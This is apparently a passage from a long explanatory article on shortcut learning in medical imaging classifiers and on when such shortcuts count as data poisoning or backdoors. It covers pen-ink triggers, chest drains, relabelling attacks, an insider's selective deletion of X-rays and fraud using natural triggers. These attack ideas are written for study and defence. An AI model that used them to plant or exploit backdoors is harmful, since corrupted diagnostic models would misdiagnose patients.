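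How the product came to respond to ink is less clear. The most obvious explanation is that ink correlated with malignancy in its training images, though it hardly did in the ISIC images that Nikulins and colleagues counted. A model can also react to an unfamiliar object without having learned anything about it, as the retrained network did. Or dark violet ink might resemble the blue-grey pigment of some melanomas.

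Ultrasound allows a before-and-after comparison without digital editing, since a screen recording shows the same frozen frame with and without text and calipers. Lin and colleagues analysed 110 such recordings from one hospital, using a segmentation model developed on 3,775 third-trimester images. They compared the model's outline at the start of annotation with its outline at the end. The Dice overlap between the two, which would be 1 if the annotations had made no difference, was 0.95 for the abdomen, 0.92 for the femur, 0.89 for the head and 0.82 for the cervix, though only ten recordings showed a cervix.

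They then repeated the comparison with a model trained on images from which they had removed the annotations. Its overlaps were between 0.95 and 0.99. Unlike the patches in the skin experiment, text and calipers therefore hardly disturbed a model that had never trained on them, so unfamiliarity cannot explain much of the effect on the original model. That model had learned to use the annotations. They shifted its outlines rather than making them appear or disappear, but a shift can matter when doctors measure the fetus from the outline. Such shifts are also likely in practice, because live guidance during a scan has to work before any annotations exist.

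The image border had a more drastic effect on skin segmentation. Centred lesions and zero padding had together turned it into a cue for background. Lin and colleagues showed this by cutting each test image into quarters and keeping one at random, which left many lesions against an edge. The model's accuracy fell with distance from the centre, and it marked almost no pixels at the edge as lesion. A model trained on similarly cropped images did not have this problem.

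Enlarging a quarter of the image to full size makes the lesion look bigger, which could itself confuse a model, but this would not explain why the errors concentrate near the border. Popular benchmark collections of lung, brain and prostate scans also tend to centre the structure of interest. Lin and colleagues report that fewer than 15% of papers on skin-lesion segmentation since 2014 used random cropping.

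### Comparing patients with and without a device

A chest drain is harder to remove from an X-ray than text is from an ultrasound image, because the tube crosses the region that the model needs to examine. Instead of removing the drain, researchers have mostly divided patients with a collapsed lung into those with a visible drain and those without, then measured how well a model distinguishes each group from patients whose lungs have not collapsed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues both ran such tests and found that the models did better on the X-rays with drains.

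This result is expected if the model uses the drain as a shortcut, but it has other possible explanations. Doctors are more likely to insert a drain when the collapse is large, and a large collapse is easier to see, so a model that ignored drains might still do better on films with drains. However, a working drain re-expands the lung and makes the signs of collapse fainter, which would bias the comparison the other way. The subgroup scores alone cannot show which effect is larger. They also cannot show whether the drain flips the output, because no film appears both with and without it.

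The model misses untreated cases whether it relies on the tube or the disease in those cases is harder to detect, so the cause matters less to patients. But knowing the cause is essential for anyone investigating a suspected backdoor, because only a model that responds to the tube itself has learned something like a trigger.

An image can mix several kinds of information about a patient's care. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, describe models that used such information to predict fractures. In these cases, researchers may have no single object, such as a drain or a pen mark, to sort the films by.

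### Contrast, sharpness and the traces of a scanner

Contrast and sharpness depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the picture. These scanner traces are difficult to study because disease also appears as differences in contrast, so a researcher cannot simply remove them. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, devised a test for these traces in a collection of images that does not involve disease.

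Researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from one American hospital into two equal groups, altered the sharpness of every X-ray in one group, and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because all the X-rays were normal, the network could learn only the difference in sharpness. They trained a second network the same way for contrast. Before using these detectors, they tested them on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system that had collected its positive and negative X-rays in the same hospitals over the same period. The detectors could hardly separate the two classes, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56 across five network designs. When the researchers altered the X-rays in one class, the detectors separated the classes perfectly.

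They then applied the detectors to COVIDx, a public collection from the early pandemic that many developers had used. The sharpness detector separated its COVID-19 X-rays from the others with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detector with 0.81, though neither had been trained to recognise disease. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. If COVID-19 itself changed the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray, the detectors should have worked on those collections too.

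Zhang and colleagues also trained one ordinary COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford films. The table gives each classifier's AUROC on held-out films from its own dataset and on three outside collections.

| Training data | Own test films | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
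| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the mediocre score kept almost all of its performance on other data, where the model with the perfect score was nearly useless. The detectors prove that sharpness and contrast could have revealed the label in COVIDx, but not that the COVIDx classifier used them, since the classes in that collection also differ in other ways, such as the style of markers. Settling this would require changing the contrast or sharpness of individual films and measuring how much the classifier's output changed.

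Poor results at a new hospital are also ambiguous without such tests. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published models on 20,515 films from 25 hospital centres in the United Kingdom. The models performed adequately on British patients, about as well as radiologists, but poorly on 852 films from a hospital in Granada. They also routinely failed on mild cases and on patients with other lung conditions.

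Better training data had therefore removed the worst of the problem without making the models work everywhere. But some of the drop in accuracy abroad may have nothing to do with shortcuts. In the British data, a film counted as positive if the patient had a positive swab between 14 days before and 28 days after it, while the Spanish hospital required one within 24 hours. The Spanish films were also already cropped and all showed the same view. Any of these differences could lower a model's accuracy, even if the model had learned only genuine signs of disease.

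### Hiding the disease

If a model can still diagnose a lung disease when the lungs are covered, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. They trained separate models on five versions of the images. One version was complete, two had the lungs hidden, and two showed only the lungs. In each pair, one version followed the exact outline of the lungs and the other used a rectangular box. The models were trained to detect five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

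All five kinds of model performed well on films covered in the same way as their training data. The AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 for effusion, and even for pneumonia the AUROC was 0.74 with a box over the lungs. A simple classifier given only the year of birth, sex and X-ray view did worse, with 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the models needed more than these basic facts to perform as they did.

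The models trained on complete films were also tested on partly hidden ones. For every condition, they did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. When the lungs were cut out along their exact outline, performance for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) was close to chance or below it. Lungs on a black background are also an unfamiliar image for these models, so the low scores don't prove that the models ignored the lungs. Scores rose considerably when the cut-out was a box, which includes the heart and the tissue next to the lungs.

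Some disease may have remained visible in the films without lungs. Removing the lungs along their exact outline leaves the heart in the picture, so a model can still legitimately detect an enlarged heart. Effusion collects around the lungs and can extend beyond the outline. The outline also reveals the shape of the lungs. The box removes most of this information, so the results with the box are more informative.

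To test what a person could still see, the researchers showed 75 films to a radiology resident with five years of experience. He found two of the 35 cases of the conditions in the films with hidden lungs. Both were in films with only the exact outline covered, and one was an enlarged heart. This supports the idea that the models used something other than recognisable signs of disease, but it is not conclusive. The resident also found the complete films difficult without knowing the X-ray view, and models can detect real signs that people overlook.

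If the cues were specific to the hospital, they should not help elsewhere. On 22,004 films from the NIH collection, the models trained on films without lungs had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63. However, the NIH films were complete, so these models faced an unfamiliar kind of image as well as a new hospital. The models trained on complete films did only somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, in which doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The models relied on the disc, as one would hope. Their AUROC was 0.68 on the complete photographs, fell to 0.58 when an exact mask hid the disc and 0.44 when a box hid it, and rose to 0.78 when only the disc was visible.

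A model that uses the right part of the image can still rely on the wrong feature. Doctors judge glaucoma partly by how large the central hollow of the optic disc is compared with the whole disc, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in photographs from one class only, the disc-only model separated the classes perfectly. It had evidently become sensitive to size, although the enlarged area also contains more surrounding tissue, so size may not be the only cue. A model like this could fail in populations whose optic discs are naturally larger or smaller, and covering the disc would not have revealed the problem.

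In a few chest films, Sourget and colleagues could identify the object that influenced the model's answer. They used SHAP, a method that covers different parts of an image and calculates how much each part contributes to the output. A pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart, but so did the heart itself. The pacemaker's effect was added to that of genuine evidence, which is probably common. In other films, SHAP highlighted areas at the edge of the image where nobody could see anything relevant.

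Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) went further in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*. They trained models on knee X-rays to predict dietary habits instead of disease, namely whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. A knee X-ray contains no medical evidence of either habit. The study used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*. Medical Independent (2025) gives the AUROCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

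Knees carry some information about who drinks beer, since they differ with sex, age and build, but the models could also pick up details of how the image was made. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The experiment does not involve a mark that anyone could add or remove, so it provides no evidence about flips. Researchers might have reported an AUROC of 0.73 as a discovery if the model had predicted a plausible disease, yet the experiment shows that such a score proves little about a model when many facts about patients and equipment are correlated.

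### Sensitivity to the frame around the lungs

A heatmap provides weaker evidence than an intervention, because it estimates where a model found evidence without changing the image. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, used heatmaps to measure what they call framing sensitivity, the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings of the evidence change. Their method, class activation mapping, combines the network's last set of feature maps, weighting each by its contribution to a class. The result is a coarse picture of which regions supported the diagnosis. They then added up the heat inside and outside the lungs:

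$$\text{background share} = \frac{E_{\text{out}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

Researchers tested nine network designs on a public collection of 21,165 chest X-rays in four classes: COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacities and normal. With ordinary training, 30% to 37% of the heat in the networks' heatmaps lay outside the lungs. After training meant to keep the heat inside the lungs, 24% to 31% still lay outside.

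These numbers are hard to translate into a risk of wrong diagnoses. A class activation map has a low resolution, so some heat spills over the edge of the lungs. If a model spread its heat evenly over the picture, well over a third would probably fall outside the lungs, so the networks did concentrate on them to some extent. Framing sensitivity is also defined by changes in the prediction, which the background share doesn't measure. Predictions changed between 11% and 14% of the time when the researchers rotated the films, but a rotation alters the lungs as well as the frame.

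The accuracy figures should also be treated with caution. To balance the classes, Batchuluun and colleagues expanded the smaller ones to 5,000 films each by adding flipped, rotated, blurred and brightened copies before dividing the films into training and test sets. They do not mention keeping all versions of a film in the same set. If they did not, near-copies of training films ended up in the test set.

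*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, adds little because its figures are too inconsistent to show whether framing sensitivity is a large problem. It reports that 90% of the heat lay inside the lungs for a standard network with ordinary training. The earlier paper gives 67.5% for the same quantity and design, even though both papers print the same table of that network's correct and wrong answers. The follow-up also describes a high value as better in one place and worse in another.

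### Foundation models and edited images

Most of the models described so far learned one task from one collection. Developers increasingly start from foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images, and adapt them to particular tasks. Some of these models are vision-language models, which learn from images together with text such as radiology reports. In principle, broader training could weaken a shortcut that exists at only one hospital. It would help less with chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs.

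The evidence so far suggests that the problem persists in medical foundation models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* reported that such models performed at chance level on small lung collapses without a chest tube. Pedersen and colleagues compared the confidence of MedCLIP, a vision-language model, on films with and without drains. Both studies compared groups of patients, so the size of the collapse could also explain the results, especially in the first study.

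A shortcut in a foundation model could also spread further than one in an ordinary classifier. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in the internal representations of medical imaging models, is motivated by the concern that a shortcut in a pre-trained network can carry over into many later tasks. If a hospital adapts such a network to its own films, the resulting model might respond to a marker or device that hardly correlates with anything in the hospital's data. Investigators who looked only at the hospital's training films would find no explanation for the response and might suspect tampering.

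Image generators may let researchers run proper interventions on devices and anatomy. *RoentMod*, also from 2026, is a model that synthetically modifies chest X-rays to identify and correct shortcuts in other models. With such a tool, researchers could in principle compare the same patient with and without a disease while the drain stays in place, which would avoid the main weakness of the subgroup tests.

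However, the edit must not leave a trace of its own. Zhang and colleagues applied their contrast detector to a mixture of real normal X-rays and synthetic ones from another generator, RoentGen. The AUROC was 0.05, so the detector separated the two kinds almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse order. The synthetic films looked realistic, but their contrast alone was enough to distinguish them from real ones. If a model's answer changes after a generator edits a film, researchers therefore also need to edit some films without changing the feature they are testing, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their random patches.

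## When a shortcut counts as poisoning

Nauta and colleagues pasted calibration charts beside cancers in images, and their model classified 81% of the cancers as benign. That rate might be high enough for a deliberate attack to count as successful, but nobody had attacked the model, and the training photographs that linked charts with benign lesions were genuine. Whether this counts as poisoning depends on whether the term is defined by what somebody intended, what somebody did to the data, or how the trained model behaves.

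### Intent, alteration and effect

Most published definitions of data poisoning include intent. NIST defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who introduce maliciously manipulated data. The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices with AI describes it as "deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data". *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses intent to separate poisoning from model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on the output of earlier models. Both problems start with bad training data, but the cause is generally natural drift in collapse and an adversary's strategy in poisoning.

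Other descriptions of poisoning focus on what happens to the data. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned datasets, distinguishes attacks that alter labels from attacks that alter images and leave the labels correct. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) notes that poisoning attacks nearly always modify the training data. Both papers assume an attacker, but an auditor can look for alterations without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing the training files with the hospital's originals. It is less clear what counts as an original, because developers crop and resize nearly every medical image before training. If a dermatologist draws on a patient's skin before photographing it, the marks are already in the hospital's file.

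One argument for defining poisoning by its effect is that patients are affected only by how the model behaves. The closest definition of this kind is one researchers wrote for backdoors.

### A definition of backdoors that leaves out their origin

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, say that a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it meets four conditions:

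1. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
2. Adding the trigger makes it give the target answer (exploitability).
3. The same trigger works on most inputs from the class under attack, so an attacker needn't design a new one for each image.
4. A person would classify the input the same way with or without the trigger.

Let $f$ be the model, $f^h$ a person's classification, $g$ the operation that adds the trigger, $v$ the class under attack and $t$ the target class. Slightly simplified, the conditions are

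$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right] \le \eta, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \in v}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)), t)\right] \le \tau, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f^h(g(x)), f^h(x))\right] \le \delta$$

where $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\delta$ are small thresholds. The middle inequality covers both exploitability and the need for a single trigger, because it averages over all images in the class while $g$ stays the same. Nothing in the formulas refers to an attacker or to the training data. Tao and colleagues compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which are just as exploitable when a programmer created them by mistake.

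They then searched 54 models from trusted sources that nobody was known to have tampered with. Twenty were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 20 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The other 14 classified text, and none of the models was medical. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. They call these backdoors "inherent", but the preprint, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), called them "natural". A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet model assign 94% of 50,000 test images to a single class. The patch in a deliberately poisoned model that they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

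The researchers searched for triggers using a computer with access to the model and, in most cases, a few hundred images or fewer. The computer adjusted each trigger until the model gave the target answer, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. Some of the resulting triggers were random-looking pixel patterns that a camera would be unlikely to record. The survey therefore shows that ordinary models have weaknesses that someone could exploit, but it provides little evidence about how models respond to objects that appear in pictures by chance.

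There is some evidence that the weaknesses come from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three models on random selections of 80% of CIFAR-10, and a trigger made for one model worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. However, any two such selections share at least 60% of the full dataset, so this is weak evidence about models from different hospitals.

The condition about human judgement is the weakest part of the survey. The researchers did not show the altered pictures to people, but assumed that a person's answer would stay the same if the change was small enough, for instance in the number of pixels. One kind of trigger succeeded 99.95% of the time on average in the CIFAR-10 models, but it replaced half of the picture with material from another class, so many people would probably have changed their answer too.

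This condition is even harder to apply in medicine. A radiologist who sees a chest drain has good reason to suspect a collapsed lung, and a dermatologist who sees ink around a mole can tell that a colleague was worried about it. Adding either one to an image could reasonably change a doctor's opinion. A calibration chart has no such meaning, and Nauta and colleagues made sure it did not cover the lesion. Their skin model therefore comes close to having a natural backdoor as Tao and colleagues define it. The thresholds have no fixed values, so it is unclear whether 81% is close enough.

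Tao and colleagues do not call such models poisoned; they argue that attackers do not need poisoning. Defining poisoning by effect alone would extend the term to any model with a backdoor vulnerability, including all 54 models in the survey. The term would then be little help in finding the models that somebody attacked.

### Pen marks with changed labels

The pen-mark experiment by Nikulins and colleagues is a useful test of these definitions because they changed only labels. Of the marked photographs they put in the malignant class, 41 were malignant and 294 were benign. The false labels made up 4.4% of the dataset, which had 3,350 photographs in each class.

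They trained ResNet-50, a standard network, on 70% of these photographs. It reached 95% accuracy on the test set and an attack success rate of 96%. In the example they show, the heatmaps highlighted the ink but not the mole, and the model rated the mole as malignant with 100% confidence. They report similar confidence for pen marks of different shapes and sizes.

The experiment shows convincingly that relabelling can work, but the 96% is a rough figure. The test set contained a tenth of the photographs, so if the researchers divided the marked ones in the same proportion, it included about 34 of them, of which about four really were malignant. The test set also included relabelled photographs, so the 95% accuracy presumably counts the model as correct when it agreed with a false label.

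It is also unclear how much of the effect the ink caused. The model classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, which the researchers interpret as a strong bias towards that class. Some marked moles might therefore have been classified the same way without the ink. Digitally removing the marks from the test photographs would have helped to settle this, as would training a second model on the same photographs with their true labels, but the study reports neither.

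This experiment can count as poisoning under all three definitions because the researchers played the part of an attacker, changed labels, and made the model respond as an attacker would want. A definition limited to pixel changes would exclude it, but NIST counts label flipping as data poisoning. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) applies the same method to everyday photographs and proposes using physical objects that already appear in them as triggers. The published version, *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, describes how "careful relabeling" turns existing photographs into training data for an attack.

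The definitions lead to different conclusions if the same labels arise by accident. A clinic's software might record every photograph with pen marks as "suspicious", and a later program might export "suspicious" as "malignant". The training files could be identical to those of Nikulins and colleagues, and training would produce the same kind of model. The labels would be just as false, but nobody would have intended any harm.

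### Which way the ink points

A model trained on the true labels might have learned the opposite rule, that ink means benign. Whether ink favours one diagnosis or the other depends on how common malignant images are in the collection from which the marked photographs came. If $\pi$ is their share, the likelihood ratio of ink for malignancy is the odds of malignancy among the marked photographs divided by the odds in the whole collection:

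$$\text{LR} = \frac{41}{294} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

| Malignant share of the collection | Likelihood ratio of ink | Ink points towards |
|---:|---:|---|
| 2% | 6.8 | malignant |
| 10.5% | 1.2 | malignant, but barely |
| 12.2% | 1.0 | neither |
| 50% | 0.14 | benign |

Nikulins and colleagues do not report the share for the images they searched. The 10.5% row is the earlier estimate based on images from Rieger and colleagues, and the 2% is only an illustration.

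How developers select images from the collection also affects whether ink is associated with cancer or with benign lesions. Suppose the collection contains 3,350 malignant photographs (2% of the total) and 164,150 benign ones. A developer who wants equal classes might keep all the malignant photographs and draw 3,350 benign ones at random. About six of these benign photographs would have ink, compared with 41 of the malignant ones, so ink would be associated with cancer. But if the developer kept every marked photograph, as Nikulins and colleagues did, and filled the rest of the benign class with unmarked ones, 294 benign photographs would have ink, and ink would be strongly associated with benign lesions. Both datasets contain the same malignant photographs, and every label in them is correct.

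The false labels in the experiment therefore did more than strengthen an existing shortcut. In a dataset assembled this way, they reversed it.

### Borderline cases

Selection alone can create or reverse a shortcut, so it can corrupt a dataset without changing any of the images or labels. The table applies the three definitions to the pen marks and to four cases in which every image and label is genuine.

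| Case | Did anyone intend to corrupt the model? | Did anyone alter images or labels? | Does the pattern control the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-marked photographs relabelled as malignant | Yes, as an experiment | Labels only | In nearly all test images |
| Chest drain that follows treatment | No | No | Possibly |
| Careless pooling of two hospitals' images | No | No | Sometimes |
| Insider who selects genuine images | Yes | No | Depends on the available images |
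| Outsider who exploits an existing shortcut | No, only to misuse it | No | If the shortcut is strong enough |

**A drain that follows treatment.** The hospital treated its patients properly and recorded the results accurately, so there was no intent to corrupt the data, and no alteration of it, that would justify calling this poisoning. The effect on the model is less clear because nobody has shown how often adding a drain to an image would change the model's diagnosis.

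The definition by Tao and colleagues also misses the main danger of a model that relies on drains, which is that it overlooks untreated patients. The model causes most of its harm when there is no drain, whereas a backdoor causes harm when its trigger is present. Someone who only tested the effect of adding a drain could miss this. NIST's glossary adds that a deliberate trigger must be rare in normal use, or it would impair the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Drains are not rare in patients with collapsed lungs, so this shortcut affects everyday use of the model even without an attacker.

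**Careless pooling.** A research group that takes its pneumonia films from one hospital and its healthy films from another creates a correlation between hospital markers and pneumonia that exists at neither hospital. Nobody altered a film, but one could call the pooling an alteration of the dataset as a whole. The group may also have been negligent, since the problem is well known.

The FDA's draft guidance would treat this as a failure of validation. It warns that models can learn spurious features, especially when different patient groups' data come from different sites, and recommends testing on subgroups and on data from several sites. It covers poisoning separately, under cybersecurity. This division seems sensible, since security measures such as better passwords would not have prevented the error.

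Suppose an employee wants a model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs. In the earlier example of 10,000 films, 90 showed a drain but no collapsed lung, and 400 showed a collapsed lung but no drain. The employee deletes these 490 films, less than 5% of the collection. The drain then predicts every remaining label, so the model can match the labels without learning to recognize the disease itself.

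This is poisoning by intent, although the insider alters no images or labels, and it fits neither category in *SAGE*. The definitions based on intent also disagree about it. NIST's definition covers any adversary who controls part of the training data, which includes deciding what to leave out. The FDA's wording is narrower because it refers to inauthentic or modified data, and the remaining films are neither. However, the same guidance separately lists manipulating training data to introduce bias as a threat. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) names "tampering with data distribution" as one method of poisoning, which describes the insider's work well.

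The case is a good reason not to define poisoning by whether files were altered. The FDA suggests cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits a file, as one protection against poisoning. Hashes would not reveal the insider's deletions unless someone had also recorded which films were in the full collection.

An honest researcher might even delete the same 490 films, because small untreated collapses are hard to label with confidence and a drain next to a healthy lung can look like a labelling error. Nikulins and colleagues excluded brain images with small or ambiguous tumours from another of their experiments, which is a normal way to obtain clear examples. The honest researcher and the insider could produce identical datasets, so only evidence from outside the data, such as messages or access records, could show which of them had deleted the films.

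However, an insider has less freedom than an attacker who edits images. Nikulins and colleagues found only 41 malignant photographs with pen marks in the images they searched, too few to make up a tenth of a class of 3,350 without adding falsely labelled images. Selection works best with patterns that are already common in one class.

Someone who had no part in training a model can also exploit a shortcut it learned. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a small change to a picture that makes an ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, because of how the tennis-ball pictures in the training data happen to look.

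Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, systematically searched ImageNet for such patterns. They looked for signals strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard chance correlations, and showed that the remaining signals changed models' predictions in predictable ways. The changes were more specific than those caused by general image corruption and occurred across model architectures. Unlike Tao and colleagues, they derived the patterns from the dataset without optimising them against a model, so an outsider who knows which public dataset a developer used might be able to prepare an attack without access to the model.

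The ImageNet results carry over to medicine only in part. ImageNet models choose among many classes, and according to a machine-written summary of Mandal and colleagues on the website DocShare, the signals moved the target class up the ranking but did not consistently put it first. If so, they are much weaker than a typical planted trigger. In a medical model with only two classes, a similar signal might change the diagnosis, or it might shift the probability without crossing the cut-off. Finding out which would require measurements on medical images.

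People could search medical datasets for possible triggers too, since large skin and X-ray collections are public. Anyone who browsed the ISIC archive could notice the calibration charts beside benign lesions and try placing one next to a cancer. Patients have little reason to hide their own melanomas, but they might gain from a false diagnosis, and a pen might be enough to get one from a product that responds to surgical ink. Nikulins and colleagues suggest that fraudsters could use triggers to obtain evidence of an illness for an insurance claim.

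Such a person attacks the model but does not poison it, because the shortcut already existed and they change only the image they submit. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion and treats it separately from poisoning. Malice by a patient or doctor therefore does not show that the training data were bad or that the developers did anything wrong.

### The case for and against "unintended poisoning"

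"Unintended poisoning" means a harmful link between a pattern and a label that arises from how people produced or collected the data, without an attacker. One argument for the phrase is that intent makes no difference to training. The loss depends on images and labels, so the clinic's faulty export would corrupt the model in the same way as deliberate relabelling, and patients would receive the same wrong diagnoses. Ordinary English also allows for accidental poisoning, as when old pipes put lead into drinking water.

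The phrase might also get security staff to look at risks they would otherwise leave to doctors and statisticians. A team that only looked for intruders would have no reason to examine calibration charts, for example. Mandal and colleagues argue that dataset auditors should treat spurious patterns as openings for an attack as well as sources of bias.

On the other hand, the phrase contradicts the definitions that security researchers and regulators mostly use. A hospital that hears its model is poisoned may therefore look for a culprit when it should be testing the model on untreated patients. Staff who merely saved or labelled the images could come under suspicion.

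"Poisoning" also suggests that the data contains something that should not be there. That is true of the clinic's false labels, but the films with chest drains are accurate records of real patients. Deleting them would leave the hospital with fewer examples of the disease. The dataset has too few films of patients with collapsed lungs and no drains.

The phrase is therefore most useful when a specific mistake in preparing the data created the harmful link, as in the faulty export or the pooled X-rays. "Shortcut" is a clearer term for the chest drain, because the hospital recorded it correctly. In both situations, it is safer to say that a model relies on a pattern than that it is poisoned, unless there is evidence that somebody meant to corrupt it.

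## Whether a planted trigger can be told from a natural feature

If a developer discovers that a model responds to pen ink, the training images seem an obvious place to look for signs of an attack. But the images may not settle the matter. The result that NIST cites, that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions, comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues. Their argument runs as follows:

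1. A trigger is a feature of the input.
2. Natural data contain rare features that go closely with one label.
3. Nobody has an adequate description of natural image data.
4. Therefore no method can separate triggers from natural features without further assumptions.

A "feature" here is any function that outputs 1 for images with some property and 0 for all others, so there is a feature for cat ears, one for chest drains and one for white squares in the corner. The definition applies regardless of how the property got into the image.

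Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate the argument with hats and tennis balls. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Models trained on these pictures then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Real cats sometimes wear hats, so it is unclear why a detector should flag such pictures. (The pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, but better editing could fix that.)

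The tennis-ball pattern works without any change to the training data because an ordinary ImageNet model already responds to it. Similarly, deer antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify other things as deer. An attacker could use these existing links in the same way as the planted link between hats and cats.

These examples make the conclusion plausible but do not prove it. The argument is also weaker for attacks that change labels, because a wrong label is a clue that does not usually accompany a natural feature. For example, a pathologist with the original biopsy results could find the 294 benign photographs that Nikulins and colleagues relabelled as malignant.

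### The premises applied to medical images

The claim that a trigger is a feature also holds for medical images. Nwadike and colleagues planted a three-by-three-pixel trigger in chest X-rays, and their model reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the X-rays that carried it. The model had learned to use the nine pixels to predict disease, much as another model might use a chest drain.

Researchers sometimes use the same pattern to study planted triggers and shortcuts. Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, changed their labels, and called the square a trigger. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which training pictures of sheep had a red square in the corner but kept their correct labels, and it calls the square a shortcut. The model often mistook sheep without the square for cows, which is the same kind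 of error as missing a collapsed lung because the image shows no chest drain.

There is good evidence that a feature can be very rare and still affect a model. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added fixed patterns to a few training images of one class in three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images each. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how many became noticeably more likely to be assigned to that class. When the pattern was random noise across the whole image, one to three training images were enough for a significant increase. Small local patterns generally had less effect.

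They also tested natural backgrounds such as autumn scenery and dim light. They removed a background from the training set, then put back a few photographs that showed it with a single kind of object. In five of nine trials, adding ten such photographs to a training set of tens of thousands significantly changed how often the model named that object in other pictures with the same background. A significant change can still be small, so these results do not show that ten photographs of inked moles would be enough to control a skin classifier.

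Natural patterns such as rulers and drains are often not rare in medical data, and some features that are rare are real signs of disease. For example, an unusual form of melanoma might appear in a dozen photographs, all correctly labelled malignant. A detector that removed every small group of similar images with the same label would remove these too.

### Whether standardised images are an exception

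Statisticians have methods for finding planted values in data, but these rely on knowing roughly how the clean data behave, for example that they follow a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs from the web. The claim that the data can't be described looks most open to challenge in medicine. A chest X-ray shows one chest in one of a few standard views, so a hospital could write down what belongs in the picture.

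That would help against some attacks. The white patch that Feng and colleagues stamped on skin photographs does not occur naturally in dermatology, so a simple rule could find it. But drains are normal in chest X-rays and ink is normal in skin photographs, so an attacker could choose a pattern from the hospital's own list.

The hospital might also know how often each object appears with each diagnosis. In the earlier example of 10,000 films, an insider deleted all 90 films that showed a drain but no collapsed lung. If the hospital knew that about 1% of films without a collapsed lung show a drain, it would expect about 89 drains among the 8,910 such films that remained, and find none. It could then be sure that the films were not a random sample. An honest researcher might have deleted the same films, though, so standardisation can show that a dataset is odd but not that someone attacked it.

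In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) considered a detector that has the whole training set and knows the exact probability of every possible clean image, but knows nothing about the attack. They proved that if the number of possible images is unlimited, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than chance.

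Real images have a finite number of possible values, so Pichler and colleagues also calculated how many training examples a universal detector would need to keep its error rate at 10%. It would need at least 100,000 records for a table of heart-disease patients and at least $10^{3697}$ pictures for CIFAR-10. For a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, their formula gives about $10^{60416}$.

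These enormous numbers apply to a detector that must work for every kind of clean data and every backdoor. Actual X-rays are far less varied, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work against particular attacks. Their proof also allows detection to succeed when the images carrying the trigger could never occur in clean data, since a detector with full knowledge of the clean data need only look for an impossible image. A white patch might meet this condition, but ink does not because it can appear in clean images.

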